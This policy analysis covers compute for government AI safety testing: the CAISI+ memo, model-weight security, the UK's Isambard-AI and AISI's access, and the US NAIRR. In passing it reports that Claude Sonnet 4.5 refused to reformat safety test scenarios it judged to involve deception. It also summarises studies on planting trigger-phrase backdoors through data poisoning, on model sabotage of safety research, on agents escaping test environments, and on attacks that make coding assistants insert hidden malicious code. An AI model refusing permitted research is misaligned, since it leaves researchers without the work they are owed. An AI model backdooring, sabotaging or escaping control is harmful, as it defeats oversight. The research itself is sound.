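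The whole organisation would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Of all staff, 25 to 35% would work on security operations, which include attempts to misuse the models. The memo compares these costs with the $400 million to $600 million that the Department of Energy typically spends on building a supercomputing facility.

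Chips would account for at most a tenth of the set-up cost. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 512 would cost about $15 million. Servers and networking would add to that, but Congress could double the number of chips without greatly changing the total.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reached a similar annual figure by starting from staffing costs. It estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Institute set aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for compute, or a little under $6 million. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 260 GPUs all year, which is within the range in the CAISI+ memo. But these would be ordinary rented GPUs, and the estimate has no separate item for a building that could keep out foreign intelligence services.

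CAISI's actual funding is much lower. The think tank puts it at about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, from the $10 million that Congress appropriated and a share of a loan from a federal technology fund. The president requested $27 million for 2027, less than half of the lowest running cost in the CAISI+ memo.

Under the memo's schedule, security research and procurement for the secure core would start in the first six months, and construction would begin only after 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, CAISI would borrow classified computing facilities from the national laboratories.

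### Security Level 5

The memo says the core should meet Security Level 5, the highest level in a framework by RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state attackers. Level 5 should stop most of their attacks even when stealing the weights is one of their top priorities.

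No company or government can buy such a site ready-made, because reaching Level 5 would take new research as well as construction. The memo cites a finding by Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that works on AI and national security, that neither existing data centres nor AI developers are secure enough to stop this kind of theft. The memo concludes that without a sufficiently secure cluster, CAISI+ couldn't hold models' weights at an acceptable risk of theft, and that this would severely limit its testing.

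This standard is reasonable even if the developers themselves are below Level 5 and the government has to refuse weights that already sit in a less secure building. A second copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, so it adds little risk only if the government guards it much better than the developer guards the original. If the developer's site and the government's each had a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be nearly 10%. If the government's site had only a 0.5% chance, the total would be about 5.5%.

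Keeping the copy for only a short time also limits the risk. At a site with a 5% annual risk, holding the weights for a three-week test would add only about 0.3 percentage points. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops with developers, testers and security specialists, list access that outlasts its purpose among the main risks of outside testing. Their framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but a government copy that nobody deletes poses the same problem. Short loans suit testing before release but are much less useful for a freeze, when researchers would need the weights for months and a developer might no longer be willing to lend them.

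The government could also raise security at the developers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of doing so, drawing on seven existing security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They judged that legally enforced standards would protect best against foreign states but cost industry the most, and that self-regulation would protect least. Stricter rules for developers would presumably make them less willing to send weights to a government site with weaker protection than their own.

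A shared research supercomputer falls well short of Level 5. Its users log in over the internet and run code that they wrote or downloaded. Their jobs share a network and a storage system, and administrators can usually read any file. A spy could exploit any of these. An air gap would block access over the internet, the most obvious route, but it would also shut out the scientists the government built the machine for. The operator could instead isolate some of the racks and give them their own network, storage and vetted staff. That would be a good deal safer, but those racks would no longer be part of the shared machine, and the operator would need to do the work before an emergency began.

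Isolation also has to keep the AI agents being tested from getting out. Test environments have failed to contain agents before, and AISI acknowledged in its October 2026 update on the security of its evaluations that work remained. With an air gap, an agent that escapes from its test environment can't reach the internet. But testers have to build copies of any websites and software libraries the agent needs, and bring in every update by hand.

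The developer has to trust a government site, even a very secure one. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of a trusted cluster between two states that distrust each other. The state under inspection controls the outer room, where it limits the data that can leave and checks people on their way out. The inspecting state supplies, secures and operates the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a similar "mutually verified data center". They think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort.

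A developer and its own government could share control in the same way. If the outer room let out at most one gigabyte of test results a day, a thief using that connection would need almost three years to extract the 1,050 gigabytes of Mistral Large 4. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the guards at the door are also needed.

Developers may accept less than Level 5 security from a government they trust, and OpenAI has already let Los Alamos National Laboratory host one of its models. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models because their weights are already public. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, but a government can run and fine-tune them on an ordinary research supercomputer as soon as enough chips are free.

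## Isambard-AI and the share reserved for the UK's AI Security Institute

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the UK's most powerful public computer and is probably where AISI would run a frontier model if it had the weights. It has more than ten times as many GPUs as the 512 at the top of the CAISI+ memo's range. But it is a shared research computer, so AISI's capacity depends on how much of it the government sets aside and how quickly other users can be moved off.

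### The machine

The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol operates. The university's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) gives the specifications. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each joining an H100 GPU to a conventional processor. The GPU has 96 gigabytes of fast memory and the processor has another 120. Four GH200s form a node, in effect one server, and there are 1,362 nodes.

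One copy of Mistral Large 4 would occupy 16 chips, or four nodes, so the whole machine could run 340 copies. Fine-tuning every weight of that model requires 16.8 terabytes of memory, which would take 175 chips using GPU memory alone. Using CPU memory as well would reduce that to 80 chips, or 20 nodes, but training would be slower.

Isambard-AI draws under 5 megawatts of power, or about 900 watts per chip, according to its designers (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). Each of the new centres that the government wants private companies to build would draw at least a hundred times as much power as the whole machine.

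Bristol built the machine in under 18 months, while such projects commonly take three to five years. The data centre came in prefabricated modules, and the teams worked on several stages at once. A first phase of 168 chips opened in summer 2024. The first users got access to the full system in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Even at that pace, a government that ordered a computer on the first day of a freeze would wait more than a year for it.

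Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national pool of computing for AI research. The pool also includes Dawn, a smaller machine at the University of Cambridge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, funds the AIRR through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency.

### What "21 AI exaFLOPS" measures

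The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives the AIRR's capacity as 21 AI exaFLOPS. The University of Bristol gives the same figure for the 5,280 chips in Isambard-AI's second phase when they work with 8-bit numbers.

That is about 4 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip, which matches the highest speed Nvidia advertises for an H100. The chip can reach that speed only if half of the model's weights are zeros in a regular pattern, which lets it skip them. Developers rarely train large models this way. Without skipping, the speed halves to about 2 × 10^15. It halves again, to about 10^15, with the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers have used for much of their training. The whole machine's peak is then about 5.4 exaFLOPS, and a training run that reached 40% of that peak would get about 2.2 exaFLOPS.

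The choice of unit can distort comparisons between countries. Nagar and Eaves credit the American NAIRR with 3.77 exaFLOPS, equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. Isambard-AI has only slightly more chips of almost the same type, but its official figure is more than five times as high, mostly because it was counted differently.

The time needed for a training run follows from the number of chips, their 16-bit speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice:

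training time ≈ training FLOP / (5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Isambard-AI would need about three and a half months for a run of that size if no one else used it. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. A run of that size would take Isambard-AI over seven years. Using 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work could cut both times by nearly half, but the Grok 4 run would still take almost four years. xAI's Colossus cluster has about 37 times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI.

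The UK can therefore use Isambard-AI to run and alter models that others have trained, or to train small models for experiments, but not to build its own frontier model for AISI to study.

### Who gets time on it

Researchers apply for GPU-hours in calls run by UKRI. In the largest, the *AIRR compute opportunity*, a project can request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or 12 months. Each applicant must score up to five applications from a pool that doesn't include their own, and UKRI rejects anyone who doesn't return the reviews.

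UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier gets time first, and part of the selection is by lottery if there isn't enough for everyone. Some projects in the middle tier may also win time by lottery. A joint UKRI and DSIT team makes the final decision, so AISI's department has a say in who else uses the machine.

UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a smaller route that offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months. Another UKRI call for AI in science offers between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours over six months. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, has its own access. The companies it backs can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

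If all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips ran all year without a fault, they would provide 47.7 million GPU-hours (5,448 × 8,760 hours). The table compares the largest awards with that maximum. Some awards can also include time on Dawn or Zenith, which are also AIRR machines.

| Use | GPU-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum | Equivalent in GPUs running without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' route | 10,000 | 0.02% | 5 for three months |
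| AI for Science call | 1 million | 2.1% | 228 for six months |
| Sovereign AI company | 1 million | 2.1% | 114 for a year |
| AI open access call | 1.4 million | 2.9% | 160 for a year |
| Testing cluster of 512 GPUs | 4.5 million | 9.4% | 512 for a year |

Even the smallest award would be useful to a tester. Running AISI's 71 cyber tasks five times each on a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take 16 GPUs about two weeks, or 5,400 GPU-hours. Running 512 GPUs all year would use as many GPU-hours as three of the largest open-access projects combined.

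Isambard-AI has little spare capacity. It supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for access was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). An equal split of all the machine's time would have given each project less than 48,000 GPU-hours.

The priority areas of the open access call are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety is not among them. A safety researcher outside government could try to fit a proposal under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, or ask AISI for some of its computing time.

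### AISI's guaranteed access

Action 5 of the roadmap guarantees AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit dedicated access. Each is to have "sustained capacity" and decide how to use it, so AISI doesn't have to compete in UKRI's calls. The UK government lists evaluating models, red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and analysing frontier risks among AISI's intended uses.

The roadmap gives no figure for AISI's share. Ministers confirmed the guarantee in a written statement of 21 July 2025, the UK Parliament's *Publication of the UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), also without a figure. Slides from a cybersecurity workshop held by the Science and Technology Facilities Council, STFC (2024), show that the operators had planned for AISI from early on. A capacity-management diagram in the slides lists the institute beside the shares of the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, which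 hosts the machine, but doesn't give their sizes. techUK responded to the roadmap that "more detail is needed" on the new allocation system.

AISI says it has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but that doesn't settle what share of Isambard-AI is reserved for it. UKRI puts total government investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at a little over £350 million by 2030, so most of the £1.5 billion must refer to other machines, some of which may not exist yet.

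AISI could afford to rent a moderate amount of computing instead. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 512 GPUs would cost about $11 million a year, or roughly an eighth of its £66 million budget. In ordinary times, the guaranteed share mainly saves AISI money. It would matter much more in a freeze, when cloud companies might be unable or unwilling to rent out their chips.

### Clearing the machine in an emergency

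The government can already displace other users. The conditions of the open access call allow UKRI and DSIT to pause a project's access to make room for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to reschedule the work. The roadmap also includes a principle of "acting fast in times of crisis", with public health threats and security scenarios as examples. A halt to AI development on safety grounds would presumably count as a security scenario.

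The conditions do not set a minimum notice period, limit how long a pause can last, or define an urgent requirement. They apply to researchers who applied through UKRI, while the Sovereign AI Unit's companies have their own guarantee. A start-up that depends on its million GPU-hours would have a stronger reason to object than a university department. Ministers would have to decide whether AISI's needs came before those of the companies.

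Stopping users' jobs would be fairly quick. The machine uses Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to nodes, so administrators can cancel jobs and hold back new ones. Users would lose only the progress their programs had made since last saving. Making the empty nodes safe for a closed model's weights would take longer.

Cloud companies usually keep customers apart by giving each one a virtual machine. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design*, a 2024 paper on the security of Isambard-AI and its sister machine, explains that this approach doesn't transfer easily to a supercomputer, where programs run directly on thousands of GPUs for speed. The operators have instead focused on confirming each user's identity and limiting what that user can reach. According to the paper, AISI's work also requires the machine to meet the National Cyber Security Centre's framework for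 protecting important systems and, for some uses, the government's rules on classified information.

These measures would probably satisfy the owner of a moderately sensitive model. But a developer might reasonably refuse to send its most capable model to a computer with 4,000 other users.

### What AISI has run on it

AI Tech Connect, in *AISI on Isambard-AI*, calls the machine AISI's "primary evaluation rig", citing as evidence a study in which AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which reports that study, doesn't mention Isambard-AI, and the study didn't need a supercomputer.

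The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the human user and the output of the software tools. All four models are closed, so they ran on servers belonging to their developers or the developers' cloud suppliers.

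Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but their study shows how a tester depends on the developer. They could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's. For one comparison they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because the pre-release version had become unavailable.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often refused to help with safety research that they judged inappropriate. This also happened in AISI's real work, when Sonnet 4.5 once declined to reformat the text of the test scenarios on the grounds that the research involved deception. Such refusals would be a nuisance in an emergency, when researchers would want models to speed up their work. If AISI had the weights on its own machine, it could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

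There is better evidence that AISI has used Isambard-AI for research on training. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever it was given the phrase, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

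Training the 72 models in the main experiment took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated by a rule of thumb for training compute, or 175,000 GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed. The whole of Isambard-AI could train them in 32 hours. A year on 512 GPUs would allow about 25 experiments of this size, so even a modest share of the machine can support serious research on how training affects safety.

It is unclear how much of this study ran in Bristol. Souly and colleagues thank the Isambard-AI team but do not say which experiments used the machine, and they trained one group of models on Baskerville, a computer in Birmingham. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, carried out the main experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, so it may have run on Anthropic's own hardware.

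AISI has also given computing time to outside groups, including Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group that studies how early training shapes a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This appears to be the Geodesic project that the University of Bristol lists among Isambard-AI's successes.

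*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a later Geodesic paper, also used Isambard-AI and says the work was possible only because AISI granted access. But the researchers also relied on free API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models wrote training text and graded the results. A freeze that shut those services down would interrupt this sort of research even if Isambard-AI kept running. Researchers could instead run an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, if it could write and grade well enough.

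The known projects all used small models, and they don't show that AISI has ever held the weights of a closed frontier model on Isambard-AI. AISI may well test open-weight models there, since the roadmap lists evaluation among its uses for the machine, but it has relied on developers for access to closed models.

### The access dispute of 2026

That reliance became a problem in September 2026. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* had reported in June that the Trump administration was blocking foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems. In a letter published in September, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

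On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to go to US agencies before AISI. Its sources attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a senior US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to Kelly's questions when his article appeared.

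If the models were already on general sale, AISI could presumably have used them as an ordinary customer. It would still have lost early access and the versions with fewer safeguards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report a 17-day interruption, which is exactly the time between Politico's report of 24 September and the Telegraph's report of 11 October that access had returned. The figure may therefore reflect the dates of the two news stories more than the actual loss of access, which could have begun earlier and probably did for Mythos 5.1.

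Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed in October that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he didn't name all of them, so his statement doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He also said that AISI was working with the US government on the assessments.

Isambard-AI's chips made no difference to the dispute. If copies of earlier models' weights had been stored in Bristol, AISI could have kept studying those models, but it still couldn't have tested new ones. Washington is also unlikely to let such copies leave the United States, because a government that objects to British testers using a model over a network would object more strongly to a British university's computer holding the weights.

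Parliament could require companies to submit their models to AISI before selling them in the UK. That would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but it wouldn't bind the US government. An American company facing contradictory demands from the two governments would probably obey the US government and delay its British launch. AISI's access to closed American models therefore depends mainly on diplomacy and on how useful the US government and the developers find its work.

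### The plan for 420 AI exaFLOPS

The UK government plans to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. Counted the same way as Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS, this would equal about 105,000 GH200s. The government intends to spread the capacity over several sites and suppliers, so it probably couldn't all be used for a single training run. If it could, it would complete one the size of Grok 4's in about four and a half months.

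The target is also ambiguous because the roadmap doesn't specify what numerical precision counts towards an AI exaFLOPS. Newer chips can calculate even faster with 4-bit numbers. If officials counted those operations, they could reach 420 AI exaFLOPS with much less than a twentyfold increase in useful capacity.

The roadmap includes a forecast that demand for compute at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that is right, a 20-fold increase would leave the AIRR 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than in 2025. This gap matters less for testing than for training, but AISI will also need more compute as models get larger and tests get longer.

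Some of the new capacity may be harder to commandeer than Isambard-AI. The government plans to buy cloud computing as well as supercomputers, and to form partnerships in which private companies build and possibly operate the machines. It intends to keep "strategic control" of them. AISI's access in an emergency will depend largely on whether these contracts contain a right to pause other users, like the one in UKRI's conditions, and whether that right would still apply during a freeze that covered the supplier.

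Spending is due to rise gradually and pass £300 million in 2029, so much of the capacity may arrive near the end of the period. There are signs of earlier progress, as some UKRI calls have offered time on Isambard-AI and Cambridge's Dawn, while the newcomers' route pairs Isambard-AI with Zenith.

Edinburgh is due to get a new national supercomputer in 2027, with a budget of up to £750 million that is separate from the AIRR's. It will replace ARCHER2, which scientists use for modelling and simulation, and will also run AI. The government expects it to be powerful enough that it would have ranked among the world's top five supercomputers in 2025. Climate modellers, physicists and engineers will have priority for much of its time, and the roadmap doesn't specify whether its guarantee to AISI covers the Edinburgh machine.

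## The US National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, runs NAIRR, a programme that matches researchers with machines belonging to universities, federal agencies and companies. NAIRR owns no supercomputer itself, whereas its UK counterpart, AIRR, has Isambard-AI at its centre. To use NAIRR for testing or for emergency safety research, a government would have to reach terms with the owner of each machine.

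### From pilot to operations center

In 2020 Congress called on NSF to form a task force on whether the country could build a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and the task force finished its work in April 2023. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with 11 federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profits. The pilot had no budget of its own at first, so NSF relied on supercomputers it was already paying for and on what its partners donated. Three months after the launch, Congress had not yet appropriated any money for the pilot, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources* (Antypas, 2024), a presentation by the director of the NSF office that houses NAIRR.

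The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations center. A year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out spending that money on buying or running the hardware that researchers use, or on competitions to select and fund new machines. The center will use about $7 million a year to coordinate the machines' operators, train and support users, and run a website where researchers apply. The San Diego center's announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), says the strategy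 is to integrate "leading existing capabilities rather than build isolated infrastructure".

The center doesn't yet control who gets computing time. Separately funded teams from the pilot still handle applications, and the center has a year to propose how it would take over this work and two years to finish the change. If an emergency came before September 2028, NSF might have to direct both the center and these teams.

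### How researchers get time

Applicants must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, but most resources don't require US citizenship. Universities and non-profits qualify, and some companies may. The work must involve AI, finish within 12 months and produce openly available results. NAIRR gives successful applicants computing time, cloud credits or software but doesn't pay their salaries.

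*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application procedure. A team submits a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers judge whether it fits the programme's priorities, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs the amount it has requested. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the approved projects to machines, and may change the amount or the machine. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks. A smaller start-up award takes two weeks to approve, but it covers a single resource for up to three months.

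Requests have no formal size limit. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a training session for applicants, gives an example of an excellent request, for 50,000 GPU-hours on one machine and 25,000 hours on a second machine with Intel chips. On chips like Isambard-AI's, 50,000 GPU-hours would cover about nine runs of AISI's 71 cyber tasks on a model the size of Mistral Large 4. The session's example of a weak request is for 18,000 hours on servers with four GPUs each, based on earlier experiments that took only one or two thousand GPU-hours. Awards can be small. A group led by David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

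By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch's figure of about 900 also includes educators.

### The machines and their capacity

Dahan and colleagues list the GPUs in each federally supported machine. Five have Nvidia H100s or the closely related chips used in Isambard-AI. The table's last column shows how many copies of Mistral Large 4 each machine could run if it did nothing else, at 16 chips per copy.

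| Machine | Operator | H100-class GPUs | Copies of Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 | 38 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 | 28 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 | 8 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 | 5 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 | 5 |
| Total | | 1,360 | 84 |

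Vista alone has more than 512 chips, the top of the CAISI+ memo's range, and either Vista or DeltaAI could fine-tune every weight of Mistral Large 4. All five systems together have a quarter as many chips as Isambard-AI, and researchers can't easily combine them for one large job because they are in different cities.

Their peak speed, counted in 16-bit operations, is about 1.4 exaFLOPS. The list also includes around 900 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, which add about 0.3 exaFLOPS. The sum, about 1.7 exaFLOPS, is less than half of the 3.77 that Nagar and Eaves give for NAIRR as a whole. The difference may come from company donations or another way of counting. Cerebras, a chip company, has alone offered "up to four" exaFLOPS, which is more than Nagar and Eaves's total, so the published figures are clearly not all in the same unit.

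NAIRR users also share some of these machines with users of ACCESS, an older programme through which NSF allocates time for scientific computing in general. Demand would far exceed supply even if NAIRR had the machines to itself. OpenMined's *One Year In* mentions requests for 100 million GPU-hours, but all the Nvidia GPUs on the federal list, about 3,500 including models several generations old, could provide at most 31 million a year. These requests show only that researchers want computing time, though OpenMined takes them as a sign that computing power is available and that researchers mainly lack data.

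The best-known donations are cloud credits. Microsoft offered $20 million in credits, and Nvidia offered $24 million of computing on its own cloud service. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, these would together buy 17.6 million GPU-hours, or about 2,000 GPUs for one year. Credits can be used only once, whereas the supercomputers provide new hours every year until they wear out.

### What Congress has paid

Summaries of the final spending agreement by the University of Colorado and Federal Budget IQ put NAIRR's funding for fiscal year 2026 at $30 million, so reports of a $400 million increase appear to be wrong. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, reports the same amount in the bill that the House passed. A Senate committee had also proposed $30 million the previous July, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*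 (2025).

An increase of $400 million would also be out of proportion to the office that runs the programme. The office spent $249 million in total in fiscal year 2025, across about 380 awards (NSF 2026). Its budget does not cover construction of a new national computing facility in Texas, which is funded from a separate account and should eventually give NAIRR users much more capacity.

If NSF spent all $30 million on rented GPUs at $2.50 an hour, it could keep about 1,370 running all year, almost exactly the number of H100-class chips it already has access to. That funding is not secure. The president's request for 2027 would cut NSF's total budget by 54.7% to $3.96 billion, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026 and gave NSF more than twice what the president had requested.

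### How much goes to AI safety

The resource's first call, in January 2024, sought projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways of testing it (Dillon, 2024). NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects from that call in May. Their topics included the safety of language models, but also aquatic science and agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

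The current priorities are broader. The first is to advance AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust", and the others include automating research, using sensitive data and training students. These priorities still suit safety researchers better than the UK's main open call, which doesn't list safety. But NAIRR doesn't pay for the research itself, and other NSF grants for related work have become less certain. Government Executive reports that NSF began terminating grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes.

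NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* does not report what share of awards or computing time went to safety and evaluation. An outside researcher could roughly estimate it from the abstracts and resources listed for every project on the NAIRR website, though the terms "trust" and "security" cover a lot of work that has little to do with frontier models.

The review describes two relevant projects but doesn't give their GPU-hours. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal, and found that such attacks were possible. This is useful research on how AI systems fail, but checking a particular frontier model before release is a different task.

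The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, is closer to what a freeze would require. It uses DeltaAI to let researchers around the country examine the internal computations of large language models, presumably open-weight ones. If private developers shut down their services, a shared system like this could save many small teams from setting up the same model separately.

### NAIRR Secure

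The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the programme for sensitive data. NSF says it is meant to explore secure environments for research on data that only approved people may use. Most of the contributions are medical. Datavant offered software that links patients' records without revealing their identities, and Palantir offered access to its data platforms at NIH.

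The January 2026 list of resources also includes a secure enclave for statistical analysis of federal data. It appears to be the test environment that NORC, a research organisation, is building for the government's science statistics agency.

These systems protect the people described in the data. A hospital can let a researcher train a model on its records while limiting what the researcher sees or takes away. NSF doesn't describe NAIRR Secure as built to protect a frontier model's weights from foreign intelligence services, and a developer would have little reason to send its weights to a facility designed for medical records. Some of the expertise would still carry over, since OpenMined, which ran the enclave pilot with AISI and Anthropic, is also a NAIRR partner.

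### Testing frontier models through NAIRR

NAIRR gives researchers access to closed frontier models only over a network, and NSF's list of contributions includes no closed model's weights. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society, and another $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Microsoft's credits can also pay for OpenAI models on its cloud. Anthropic offered ten researchers API access for work on climate change. Google offered to cooperate on red-teaming, and Meta offered to support research on its open-weight Llama models.

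OpenAI's $1 million in credits could support some small academic studies, but probably not regular testing of each new model, since Epoch AI spent more than a fifth of that sum on one mathematics benchmark.

The allocation rules also make independent testing harder. Projects must publish their results, and their abstracts appear on the NAIRR website, so a tester would struggle to keep its questions secret. The matching committee includes representatives of the companies that provide resources. An applicant who requests only government-funded machines can ask to have the application hidden from these companies, but a team that needs OpenAI's credits to test an OpenAI model cannot. OpenAI could therefore learn about the test in advance, and its representative would help decide whether the team got the credits.

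CAISI gains little from NAIRR for its own work because it already gets closed models from their developers. Its parent agency, NIST, is a NAIRR partner, but its contribution is advice on testing and risk management. Federal agencies were eligible to use NAIRR in 2024, so CAISI could apply for time to run open-weight models, but NSF's description of the programme mentions no time reserved for it.

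### What would remain in a freeze

The effect on NAIRR would depend on how strict the freeze was and how the donors responded. The table shows companies' main contributions of computing or model access, as NSF lists them, and what would probably happen to each if the government also shut down existing closed models.

| Company | Contribution | In a strict freeze |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model access | Stops |
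| Anthropic | API access for ten climate researchers | Stops |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | Closed models stop; rented chips could continue |
| Voltage Park | 1 million H100-hours | Could continue |
| Nvidia | $24 million of cloud computing | Already paused |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | Already paused |

Dahan and colleagues list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in January 2026, and the services had been paused since at least September 2025. No one had ordered a freeze, and the companies may have delivered all they had promised, but the pauses still removed the larger of NAIRR's two big cloud donations. Voltage Park's million GPU-hours are safer from a freeze on developers because its business is renting out chips, but they equal only 114 GPUs running for a year.

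The federally supported supercomputers would remain, and researchers could use them to run and fine-tune open-weight models. With all 1,360 H100-class chips, they could repeat the main data-poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues in a little over five days, but other users would have to be moved off the machines first.

NSF's call for bids doesn't give the operations center the power to pause projects in an emergency, which UKRI has. The center's duties are to coordinate, support and consult, and its staff can't cancel jobs on the machines, which universities run. NSF may have stronger rights in its separate agreements with those universities. It can also influence them through future funding, but that takes months to have an effect. The federal government has treated emergency computing separately, through a proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve.

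NSF could probably get some computing time quickly by asking. The pilot already approves start-up projects within two weeks, and the universities would be unlikely to refuse a request during a national emergency. This might free a few hundred GPUs, but a government couldn't count on it in advance. Congress could create a firmer power by adding a right to redirect computing time in an emergency to S.4441, a bill before the Senate. According to Congress Docket, the bill would establish NAIRR in law and make an NSF office responsible for its policies.

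### The case for broad access

NAIRR's defenders can fairly object that these are the wrong tests for it, because its purpose is to give ordinary researchers and students tools that only large companies can afford. One academic told NSF in 2024, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." Reserving NAIRR's best machines for a possible emergency would leave such people with even less, and most of the reserved time would go unused.

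They can also argue that an emergency would require people as well as chips. CAISI's small staff couldn't carry out a national programme of safety research alone. Hundreds of teams have gained experience running AI on large shared machines through NAIRR, and more than 6,000 students had used it by early 2026. The operations center will expand this training, and NSF is planning regional hubs that combine computing with teaching.

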